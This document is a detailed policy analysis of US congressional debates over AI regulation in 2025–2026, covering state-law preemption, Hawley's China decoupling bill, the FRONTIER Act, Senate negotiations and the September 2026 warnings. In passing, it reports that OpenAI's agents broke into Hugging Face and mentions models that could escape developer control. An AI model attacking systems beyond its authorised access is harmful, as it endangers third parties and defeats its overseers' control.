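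Blackburn combines similar concerns in one long draft Senate bill. It would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers, require companies to disclose AI's effects on jobs, and repeal Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. She has also worked with Democrats on a separate bill to let people control digital copies of their voice and likeness, an issue that matters to musicians in Tennessee.

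Populist conservatives say that Washington shields large firms, and many want to repeal Section 230 for that reason. They see the provision as a federal favour that let social media companies grow rich without answering for the harm they caused, and they don't want AI companies to get a similar one. That is partly why Blackburn and Greene helped to defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

Blackburn has not rejected federal preemption altogether, however. Her draft's title, whose initials spell TRUMP AMERICA AI, includes the aim of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", which is close to Cruz's complaint about a patchwork of state laws. She seems to accept that Washington may replace state protections if it offers strong ones of its own. A Republican who defends state authority on principle would be harder to satisfy.

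### Hawley's bill to separate American and Chinese AI

In January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban importing AI technology and intellectual property from China or exporting them there. It would also bar Americans from doing AI research in China or with Chinese organisations, and from investing in Chinese AI. Hawley argued that American money and data that went into Chinese AI would eventually help China against the United States.

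Hawley's bill goes much further than the chip controls that Cotton and Banks want, because it would restrict the exchange of knowledge as well as hardware, which is their main target. A professor in Michigan, for example, could not write a paper on machine learning with a colleague in Beijing. An American start-up apparently could not build on a Chinese model even if anyone could download its weights. The ban on using Chinese models would be very hard to enforce, because copying a file leaves far less evidence than shipping chips.

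Hawley's support for separation from China is consistent with the rest of his record. He believes American technology companies put profit ahead of the country, so he has little reason to let them judge which Chinese partners are safe. Sanders has a similar reason for refusing to let them judge which models are safe. Hawley treats separation from China as the protection, whereas Sanders thinks the United States also needs China to stop.

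### Regulation, state authority and foreign bodies

Both groups want compulsory rules and reject Johnson's view that the companies can police themselves. Progressives rely more on advance permission. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a company could not start building an advanced system until officials had seen its plans. Populist conservatives rely more on courts and specific bans, such as a ban on chatbots for children. Hawley's willingness to discuss licences with Blumenthal in 2023 suggests that this division is not fixed, but most Republicans would find it hard to support a department with power over every advanced system.

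The two groups often agree on state authority, but for different reasons. Progressives defend state laws largely because the states have acted and Congress has not. They would be willing to use federal power if they had it, as the Department of Artificial Intelligence shows. Their strongest commitment to local control is the data centre bill's community veto. Greene valued state authority in its own right. If Congress proposed a strict federal law that replaced weaker state ones, some progressives might accept it, while a member like Greene might still object.

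Critics on the left and right differ most over international institutions. The Sanders-Casar bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, and its stated policy does not rule out a new body to monitor them. Populist conservatives share their voters with Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. But not all of them oppose foreign contact. A summary from Sen. Blackburn's office describes federal work on safety tests for frontier models that would include coordination with "international partners". That phrase normally suggests allies, and a conservative can much more easily defend helping Britain or Japan design a test than letting a foreign inspector into an American data centre.

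### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human AI Assembly

The Pro-Human AI Assembly brought the two sides together in Washington on 15 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, organised it around 33 principles it had issued in March, including keeping people in charge of AI and holding companies accountable. Several hundred people came. The speakers included actors, clergy and child safety advocates, among them parents of children who died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR.

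Sanders said that regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie", and complained that Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties. Bannon, who spoke next, promised that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", a word Sanders often uses. Curi (2026) observed in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that speakers largely agreed that stronger safeguards were needed but not on what they should be. Trahan argued at the event that the Commerce Department should oversee AI safety in public view, "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus", Roll Call reported.

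Bannon said a law to slow AI down would take too long and that "This is going to have to be executive action", Stan reported. Progressives who distrust Trump would be reluctant to rely on an executive order, since he could withdraw it as easily as he issued it. Trump also had no wish to issue one, and was calling the warnings a hoax that week.

The speeches differed completely on China. Sanders called on Trump to use his summit with Xi the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect" of the AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. He wanted to cut China off from chips, including smuggled ones, and from American technology in general. Hawley's decoupling bill would do much of that.

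The Assembly suggests that critics on the left and right share language, but it is weaker evidence that they would vote the same way in Congress. Bannon has never sat in Congress, and a member can applaud an attack on oligarchs without agreeing to any particular bill. The event does suggest that a Republican who votes for strict rules on AI companies could find some protection on the populist right, but it gave no sign that this protection would extend to a Republican who votes for a treaty with Xi.

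### From distrust of companies to an agreement with Beijing

Sanders bases his case for negotiating with China on a Cold War precedent. He told the Associated Press that "Ronald Reagan, arch-conservative, was smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, a communist, and that "we can do that again now". The comparison is well suited to persuading Republicans. The Senate consented to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. Senators could support it without liking the Soviet Union because American inspectors could watch the Soviets destroy the missiles.

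The comparison supports a treaty much better than a pause that the United States begins alone. Reagan put new missiles into Europe while he negotiated, and gave them up only when the Soviet Union gave up its own. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, American companies would pause on the day it became law, and diplomats would then ask China to do the same. Sanders could answer that an uncontrollable system is dangerous whoever builds it, so stopping first still removes one of the dangers. But China would have less reason to sign, because it would already have what it wanted from the United States. Republicans who admire Reagan's treaty could fairly say that he would never have negotiated it that way.

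Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who is now the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's select committee on China, made a more modest request in September, when he called for "an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections would at least give a doubtful senator evidence to examine. By asking for them, Khanna also concedes that he does not expect Beijing to keep its word without them, so left-wing support for an agreement doesn't depend on trusting China.

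Populist conservatives have shown much less sign that inspections would persuade them. Hawley in his bill and Bannon in his speech both treat contact with Chinese AI as a danger in itself. That attitude could obstruct even a strict agreement, because verification needs technical cooperation. If American and Chinese engineers had to develop a tamper-proof chip monitor together, Hawley's ban on joint research might well make their work illegal, and Congress would have to write an exemption. Senators who think every shared project helps the Chinese military would be reluctant to support one.

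Distrust of companies could still give populists a reason to consider a deal. Johnson and Cruz say that domestic rules would let China win the AI race, an argument that benefits the companies. If China accepted the same limits, the companies could no longer use that argument, and Hawley could more easily impose the liability and testing he wants. So far neither he nor Blackburn has made this case. A limited agreement that Trump negotiated directly with Xi, without an international regulator, would be easiest for them to support, but their records give little reason to expect their support.

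Distrust of companies could also lead some on the left to vote against an agreement. Warren has said that Nvidia's chief executive should be nowhere near the negotiations. If Trump traded advanced chips for Chinese promises on AI safety, she would probably see the deal as a gift to Nvidia, and progressives who support a treaty in principle might vote against it.

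## The fight over state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress has passed few rules on AI, so most American AI rules are state laws. A list on the Senate Commerce Committee's website includes a Colorado law that requires companies to take reasonable care against discrimination by high-risk systems, and a Utah law that requires some businesses to tell customers when those customers are dealing with generative AI. Colorado and several cities also banned software that sets rents. Since May 2025, Republican leaders have repeatedly tried to override such laws. The first attempt failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it.

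### The ten-year ban in the House

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill that carried President Trump's tax cuts. The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", a term that covered software whose scores or recommendations materially influence a human decision. This would include much of the software used in hiring and lending. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to deploy, as well as general laws that treat AI like anything else, such as laws against fraud. The bill included no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

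Cruz compared the idea to a 1998 law that stopped states from taxing internet access. But that law affected only taxes, whereas this one would have removed protections against discrimination and deception.

The committee approved its text on 14 May by 30 to 24, along party lines. Two days later, 40 state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress that the effect would be "sweeping and wholly destructive" of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms. They had a direct interest because they enforce their states' laws. The House passed the whole bill on 22 May by 215 to 214. Every Democrat who voted and two Republicans opposed it, and a third Republican voted "present".

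The House vote is almost no evidence of members' views on AI, because the bill was more than a thousand pages long and dealt mainly with taxes, health care and immigration. Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted in June that she had not known about the moratorium, and wrote, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there." If she had voted no, the bill would have failed by 214 to 215, though party leaders would surely have dropped the clause to keep her vote.

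### Broadband money and the Senate's budget rules

Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, a budget procedure that opponents cannot filibuster, so they needed only a simple majority. But under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision in a reconciliation bill that has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or only an incidental one, and it then takes 60 votes to keep it. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises on which provisions break the rule, and she would very probably have found that a plain ban on state laws did.

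Cruz therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. In 2021 Congress had created a $42.45 billion programme to bring broadband to places that lacked it. Under the text Cruz released on 5 June 2025, states that wanted broadband money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years, and Congress would add $500 million to the programme. MacDonough advised on 21 June that this version complied with the Byrd rule. Several days later she asked Cruz to make clear that the condition applied only to the new $500 million. He rewrote it, but Maria Cantwell argued that the wording still endangered the older grants.

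The difference mattered because it determined how much money a state could lose by refusing. An equal split of $500 million among 50 states would give each $10 million, and California would probably not have given up its AI laws for that. If Cantwell was right about the older grants, a rural state could have lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Senators from such states had reason to dislike the provision even if they had no opinion about AI.

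On 27 June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Thune and Johnson to remove the moratorium. They praised the rest of the bill, which made them harder to dismiss as opponents of the president. They objected that Congress was taking power from the states without a proper debate, and called this "the antithesis of what our Founders envisioned".

### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

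Marsha Blackburn had two reasons to resist the moratorium. She had worked for years on children's safety online, and her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses.

The exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have used that phrase against almost any child safety law that required it to change a chatbot, and a court would have had to decide how much burden was too much. Child safety groups objected, and so did allies of Steve Bannon, who had campaigned among conservatives against the moratorium.

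Blackburn withdrew from the deal on the evening of 30 June, saying that it could let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed strong federal ones on children's safety and privacy. She then joined Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, in sponsoring an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 before dawn on 1 July, with Cruz voting in favour. Thom Tillis, who had announced two days earlier that he would not run again, cast the only vote against.

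### What the 99 to 1 vote proves

The amendment to remove the moratorium needed 51 votes, because a tie would defeat it. The Democratic caucus would supply 47 if it held together. Four Republicans, Blackburn, Collins, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, had come out against the moratorium before the vote, which brought the total to exactly 51. If Blackburn had sided with Cruz, the vote would have been 50 to 50 and the moratorium would have survived, unless another Republican broke ranks. This probably explains why Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium from ten years to five to win her over.

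The other 48 votes came from Republicans who had not led the opposition. Some of them must have disliked the moratorium too, since their governors had signed the letter. But the 48 also included Cruz, who had written the provision. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, a senator would have gained nothing by voting to keep it and would have given an opponent an easy attack ad about children and chatbots. The evidence firmly shows only that a narrow majority opposed this moratorium.

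Later events support the lower count. Cruz, Thune, Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar all voted to strike the moratorium. Blackburn's March 2026 draft would override at least some state AI laws in favour of a national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. By September 2026, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a bill with Klobuchar that would also override state AI laws.

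The opponents also objected for different reasons, some of which a new proposal could address. The last column below is an inference from what they said at the time.

| Reason for opposing the moratorium | Who pressed it in 2025 | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| State authority | Greene, Ron Johnson, Republican governors | Little short of leaving state laws alone |
| Protection of children and artists | Blackburn | Firm exemptions, or a strong federal law |
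| Consumer protection | Attorneys general | Power to enforce the federal rules themselves |
| Distrust of technology companies | Hawley, Bannon | Liability and compulsory testing |
| Severe risks from advanced AI | Safety groups | Federal rules at least as strong as the states' |
| Broadband grants | Cantwell | Keeping the grants out of it |
| Dislike of the budget bill as a whole | Democrats | A separate bill |

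The last two objections disappeared once Congress passed the budget bill without the moratorium. Opponents raised the others each time someone revived the moratorium, but a sponsor who could answer two or three of them might win a majority.

### The defence bill and the executive order

Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI laws in November 2025, this time through the NDAA. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said they were considering adding preemption to the bill, and on 18 November Trump publicly asked Congress to do so or to pass a separate bill. Unlike the budget bill, the NDAA can be filibustered, so it would have needed Democratic votes.

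The same kinds of people objected as in the summer. Thirty-six attorneys general signed a new letter, and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called preemption "a subsidy to Big Tech". In early December Scalise said that the defence bill was not the best place for the measure, and the final text left it out. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a news report, described pressure from parents, faith leaders, unions, whistleblowers and state politicians. No member had to vote on the measure, so its defeat is evidence only of what the leaders thought they could pass.

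Trump had an executive order on state laws ready during these negotiations. According to the same report, congressional Republicans had persuaded him to hold it back while they looked for a bill to which they could attach the moratorium. After they failed, he signed the order on 11 December 2025.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and states on the list could lose part of their broadband money, which revived Cruz's idea without a vote in Congress. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to preempt state rules under existing laws. These steps could deter small states from regulating AI, but each depends on a judge agreeing that federal law or the Constitution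 already forbids what the state has done. Congress had just declined twice to forbid it, which may weaken the government's case.

The order also directed White House officials to draft a bill setting a single national standard, without overriding state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or state government purchasing. The child safety exception was close to the one Blackburn had negotiated in June. Trump had by then accepted in principle that some state laws would survive, and the debate in 2026 shifted to which ones, for how long and in return for what.

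### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June 2026. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft would impose federal duties on the companies it would exempt from state ones.

A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, these developers would have to hire private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. They would have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone might soon die. Fines could reach $1 million a day. The draft would also bar retaliation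 against employees who reported violations and require companies to disclose AI's part in mass layoffs. Auditors would be immune from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited, which would remove one of the usual reasons for them to be careful.

In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Laws on how people use or deploy AI would remain in force. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) identified several laws it would affect, including a California requirement to publish summaries of training data and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's federal duties closely tracked those three states' laws. For large developers, the draft would mostly move existing duties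 to the federal level and stop states from adding to them.

Republicans Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana and Democrats Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California also backed the release. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Houchin argued that the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. The Democrats put more weight on safety and jobs, and Peters called the draft only "an encouraging first step".

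House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), which also reported opposition from unions and consumer advocates. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, noted that the draft would not cover most companies that merely use AI. That helps the sponsors answer business complaints, but it also means the draft put few federal duties on those companies.

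Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. His group had already bought ads in Massachusetts against Trahan's position. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The draft met that reasonable test better on catastrophic risk than on child safety or consumer protection, where Steinhauser thought the states had done far more. The sponsors could reply that most state laws in those two areas concern the use of AI, which the draft left to the states.

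Conservatives also objected. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roy had voted for the 2025 budget bill that contained the ten-year moratorium, which is another reason to put little weight on that vote.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, again with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). It kept the June draft's Commerce Department provisions and left out the rest, including the layoff disclosures.

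The bill would regulate developers in tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on its capabilities and risks before or at release, and report critical safety incidents. A company that also had over $50 million in revenue and had spent at least $1 billion developing AI in the past three years would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. A company with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to let a licensed outside organisation assess it continuously, with access to unredacted records. The June draft set a higher revenue threshold for the middle tier, which would have exempted a laboratory that had spent billions but had little revenue.

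The assessors would judge whether a company's precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. This is hard to apply because someone would have to decide, for example, whether faster drug research is worth a one in a thousand chance that the model helps to kill a million people, an expected loss of a thousand lives. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson complained that the developer would make this judgement first, although it profits from releasing the model.

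The government could step in afterwards. If an assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals if there was new evidence. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. This bill requires only a finding of imminent risk, unlike Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill, so it could have covered the Anthropic models whose hacking abilities alarmed the Commerce Department, if officials had judged the risk serious and imminent enough.

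Two provisions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) have consequences its supporters may not want. Officials could raise the computing threshold for covered models but not lower it, so Congress would have to pass a new law to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing. The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could no longer use export law in such a case, the way they did with Anthropic.

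The preemption clause is narrower than it was in June. States could not impose their own rules on developers about transparency, outside audits or incident reports where these concern catastrophic risk. General laws, laws protecting minors and rules on the use of AI would remain, and state attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal duties. California's training data law would probably survive. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" but lists as its targets three laws that California, New York and Illinois legislators had already passed. Lawyers for those states would certainly question whether "new" covers those laws.

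Carson found no end date on this preemption, so the sponsors seem to have traded a broad three-year limit for a narrow permanent one. He also objected that state rules would lapse at once, while developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks and the market for licensed assessors might take years to develop. A company could therefore go through a dangerous period with neither set of rules in force. Congress could fix this quite easily by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin, which one of the bill's supporters, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, asked it to do.

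The FRONTIER Act had more supporters than the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought it would be hard to pass. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation liked it because it was "light-touch". Both endorsements appear in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. A sponsor's list of endorsements leaves out the bill's opponents, but this one is still informative because Bullock and Hammond would disagree about much else. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also backed the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

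The bill went to two House committees in July and had seen no further action by September, according to LegiScan. Eleven other AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Hashim and colleagues reported that by early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The original bill had won its Republican sponsors with a uniform national standard. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presented that standard as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Obernolte's absence from the revised bill suggests that the original compromise was near the limit of what he would accept, although he may also have stayed off for tactical reasons.

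### The Senate draft

In the Senate, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar negotiated a different exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised what Senate aides and others had told Reuters about it. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell which laws it would override or for how long.

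The power to block a release goes further than anything in the June draft, and Cruz's involvement is surprising given his record. He described the subject narrowly, as "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which leaves out a system that escapes its developer's control. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts to test their models. The main dispute was over who would run the tests. If companies tested their own models, the power to block a release would depend on information they chose to provide.

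People involved in the talks thought this was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027, according to Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*. OpenAI, which would gain one federal rule in place of many state ones, supported moving ahead, and its Chris Lehane urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection". Cantwell, who had voted against preemption in 2025, raised objections in public that week, and Gold (2026) expected difficulties ahead in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. The talks had stalled by the end of the month.

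| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety framework, licensed audits, incident reports | Similar, with continuous assessment of the largest developers | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
| Power to stop a model | Through a court injunction | Temporary order by the commerce secretary | Government can block a release |
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically on developing models | Transparency, audits and incident reports on catastrophic risk | State AI laws, exact scope unpublished |
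| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date | Unpublished |

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would also have overridden some state laws, but the company promised to rewrite that wording after safety groups objected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

### From state laws to international rules

The Senate's 99 votes to strike the moratorium on state AI laws are not evidence that 67 senators might accept an international agreement to regulate AI. Cantwell and Hawley could dislike the moratorium for different reasons and still vote together to strike it. Senators approving an agreement with China would all have to accept the same text, including its limits on American companies and its terms for inspecting Chinese ones.

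The reasons in the earlier table also lead to different positions once China is involved. A member worried about severe risks has reason to want rules that apply in China as well as in California. Hawley defended state laws but has also tried to end American cooperation with China on AI. Ron Johnson argued that states should be free to experiment, and a treaty that applied in all fifty would give them less freedom to do so. The attorneys general and governors, who did so much to defeat the moratorium, have no vote on a treaty. An agreement on frontier models also need not affect the laws they were defending, which covered deepfakes and rents.

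Lawmakers can support preemption without opposing international rules. If the United States promised China that it would stop a dangerous model, a federal official would need the power to do so. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would both create that power, while a group of state laws would leave it partly to California and New York. Some of the Republicans who most want to override the states are therefore helping to design the federal power that such an agreement would need.

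But the same bills contain obstacles. A president who agreed with Xi Jinping to halt certain models because of an imminent catastrophe would have to use the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. To extend the halt, the commerce secretary would have to find at least every 90 days that the danger was still imminent. The June draft would also have kept China out of American-led coalitions on AI standards unless the US trade representative certified that China was complying with world trade rules. Those coalitions were meant to promote American standards, so the exclusion is weak evidence of opposition to a safety agreement with China. But three Democrats put their names to it, including Trahan, who wants stricter rules for American developers than most of her colleagues do.

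Negotiators could avoid some of this fight by writing an agreement that sets only minimum restrictions. If both countries promised not to train models above a certain size, a stricter limit in New York would not break the promise, so Congress would not need to override it. Members who defend state authority would have less reason to object. Houchin and Cruz, who object to fifty sets of rules, would have more reason to, because American companies would face both the international limit and the state limits.

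## Whether the warnings of September 2026 moved Congress

By September 2026, Congress had been arguing over state AI laws for sixteen months. That month, researchers at the leading AI companies said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and several of the companies' executives asked for more oversight. If alarm about AI can move members from their usual positions, it should have done so then. Members of both parties made new proposals, but neither chamber held a recorded vote that month on the safety of advanced AI.

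### The warnings

The alarm had been growing since July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reported that several current Anthropic employees backed him. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026). Current and former OpenAI staff spoke out too. Within a week Amodei had proposed slowing development, and Altman and Musk were also asking for more government oversight, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

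Hubinger's figure was a personal judgement that members could not check. They paid attention because of who was speaking. Some writers on the left distrusted the companies' motives. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so fast. That suspicion fits the executives better than it fits Coxon, who gave up shares to speak.

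### The first responses in Congress

Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Lieu promoted the kill switch bill he had introduced in July. Moran, his Republican partner, was more restrained. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudent policymaking. On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican in the House, called for a special session of Congress on AI.

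Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI that week over the Hugging Face attack. By 15 September he and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill for federal testing. They argued that the summer's incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do, Solender reported.

Among the progressives, Sanders had announced his plan to ban superintelligence five days before Coxon's post. He now invited senators from both parties to a briefing on 16 September, and Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the same day. But the senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. This member still liked the idea of a select committee, because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI.

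Trump said on 10 September that he had no such concerns. Four days later he called the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity a "HOAX", comparing it to his impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Like Wimbish and Dayen, he found it suspicious that an industry would ask to be regulated. He also argued that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The Commerce Department's restrictions on two Anthropic models that summer give this some support, but the power to punish a company, or to restrict a model officials already know about, does not require anyone to test new models.

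Tillis rejected the word "hoax", but he still wanted the industry to write the first rules. Few of the others in his party's Senate conference seemed in a hurry. Republican senators barely discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch on 15 September, according to Roll Call, and John Barrasso of Wyoming, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, said he saw no solution that would get a vote. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess. Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres and gave no sign of wanting a broader one. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged the window for acting before the elections "essentially shut".

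### Two bills blocked on the Senate floor

A senator can ask the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a roll call. The bill passes unless a senator objects.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried this on 16 September with a bill that would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. Unlike Lieu and Moran's bill, his would let the companies decide whether to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, saying the requirement was so open-ended that it could cover search engines and medical software, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Lieu and Moran's revenue threshold would answer much of that complaint. Paul instead offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, which was close to what Gallego wanted, but Kennedy refused because another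 study would cause delay.

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, made the second attempt on 29 September. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. Developers would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, twice as long as Lieu and Moran would allow. The deadline would be 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security. The bill's terms appear in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

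Warner had wanted mandatory testing before Coxon became known. A bill he introduced in July would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*. A year of minimum fines would total $36.5 million, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, whose leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that a company would not have had to wait for the agency to finish testing before releasing a model. The September bill more than doubled the period of access and added standards that the board could enforce. Warner still called it "as pared down as possible" because he had left out jobs and liability.

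Two Democrats spoke in favor of the bill. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would put safety before their share price. Andy Kim, one of the China hawks, said the bill could help people "maintain control".

Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He said he shared the concern about safety and was still working on a catastrophic risk bill with Thune and Klobuchar. But those talks had stopped. Cruz told Everett and Gold that his committee could not take up a bill until the lame-duck session between the November election and January, and that he was "frustrated by that".

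His objection shows only that one senator would not let the bill pass that day, not how the other 99 would have voted. Even a senator who favoured mandatory testing might have hesitated, because the bill did not yet have a number and the Senate would have passed it without a roll call. Warner also did not show that he had 60 votes. Senators often ask for unanimous consent when they expect to fail, since it takes little effort and forces an opponent to object in public. Warner said every member he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act, but it is much easier to agree on that than on a particular bill.

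The episode is more informative about Cruz, who was evidently willing to block AI bills from either party. On 30 September he also blocked a bill from fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn that would let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). His reasons for blocking Warner's bill included the preemption he had sought since 2025.

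### The accord at the White House

While Warner and Cruz argued, Trump and Johnson had lunch with the heads of the AI companies. That day OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

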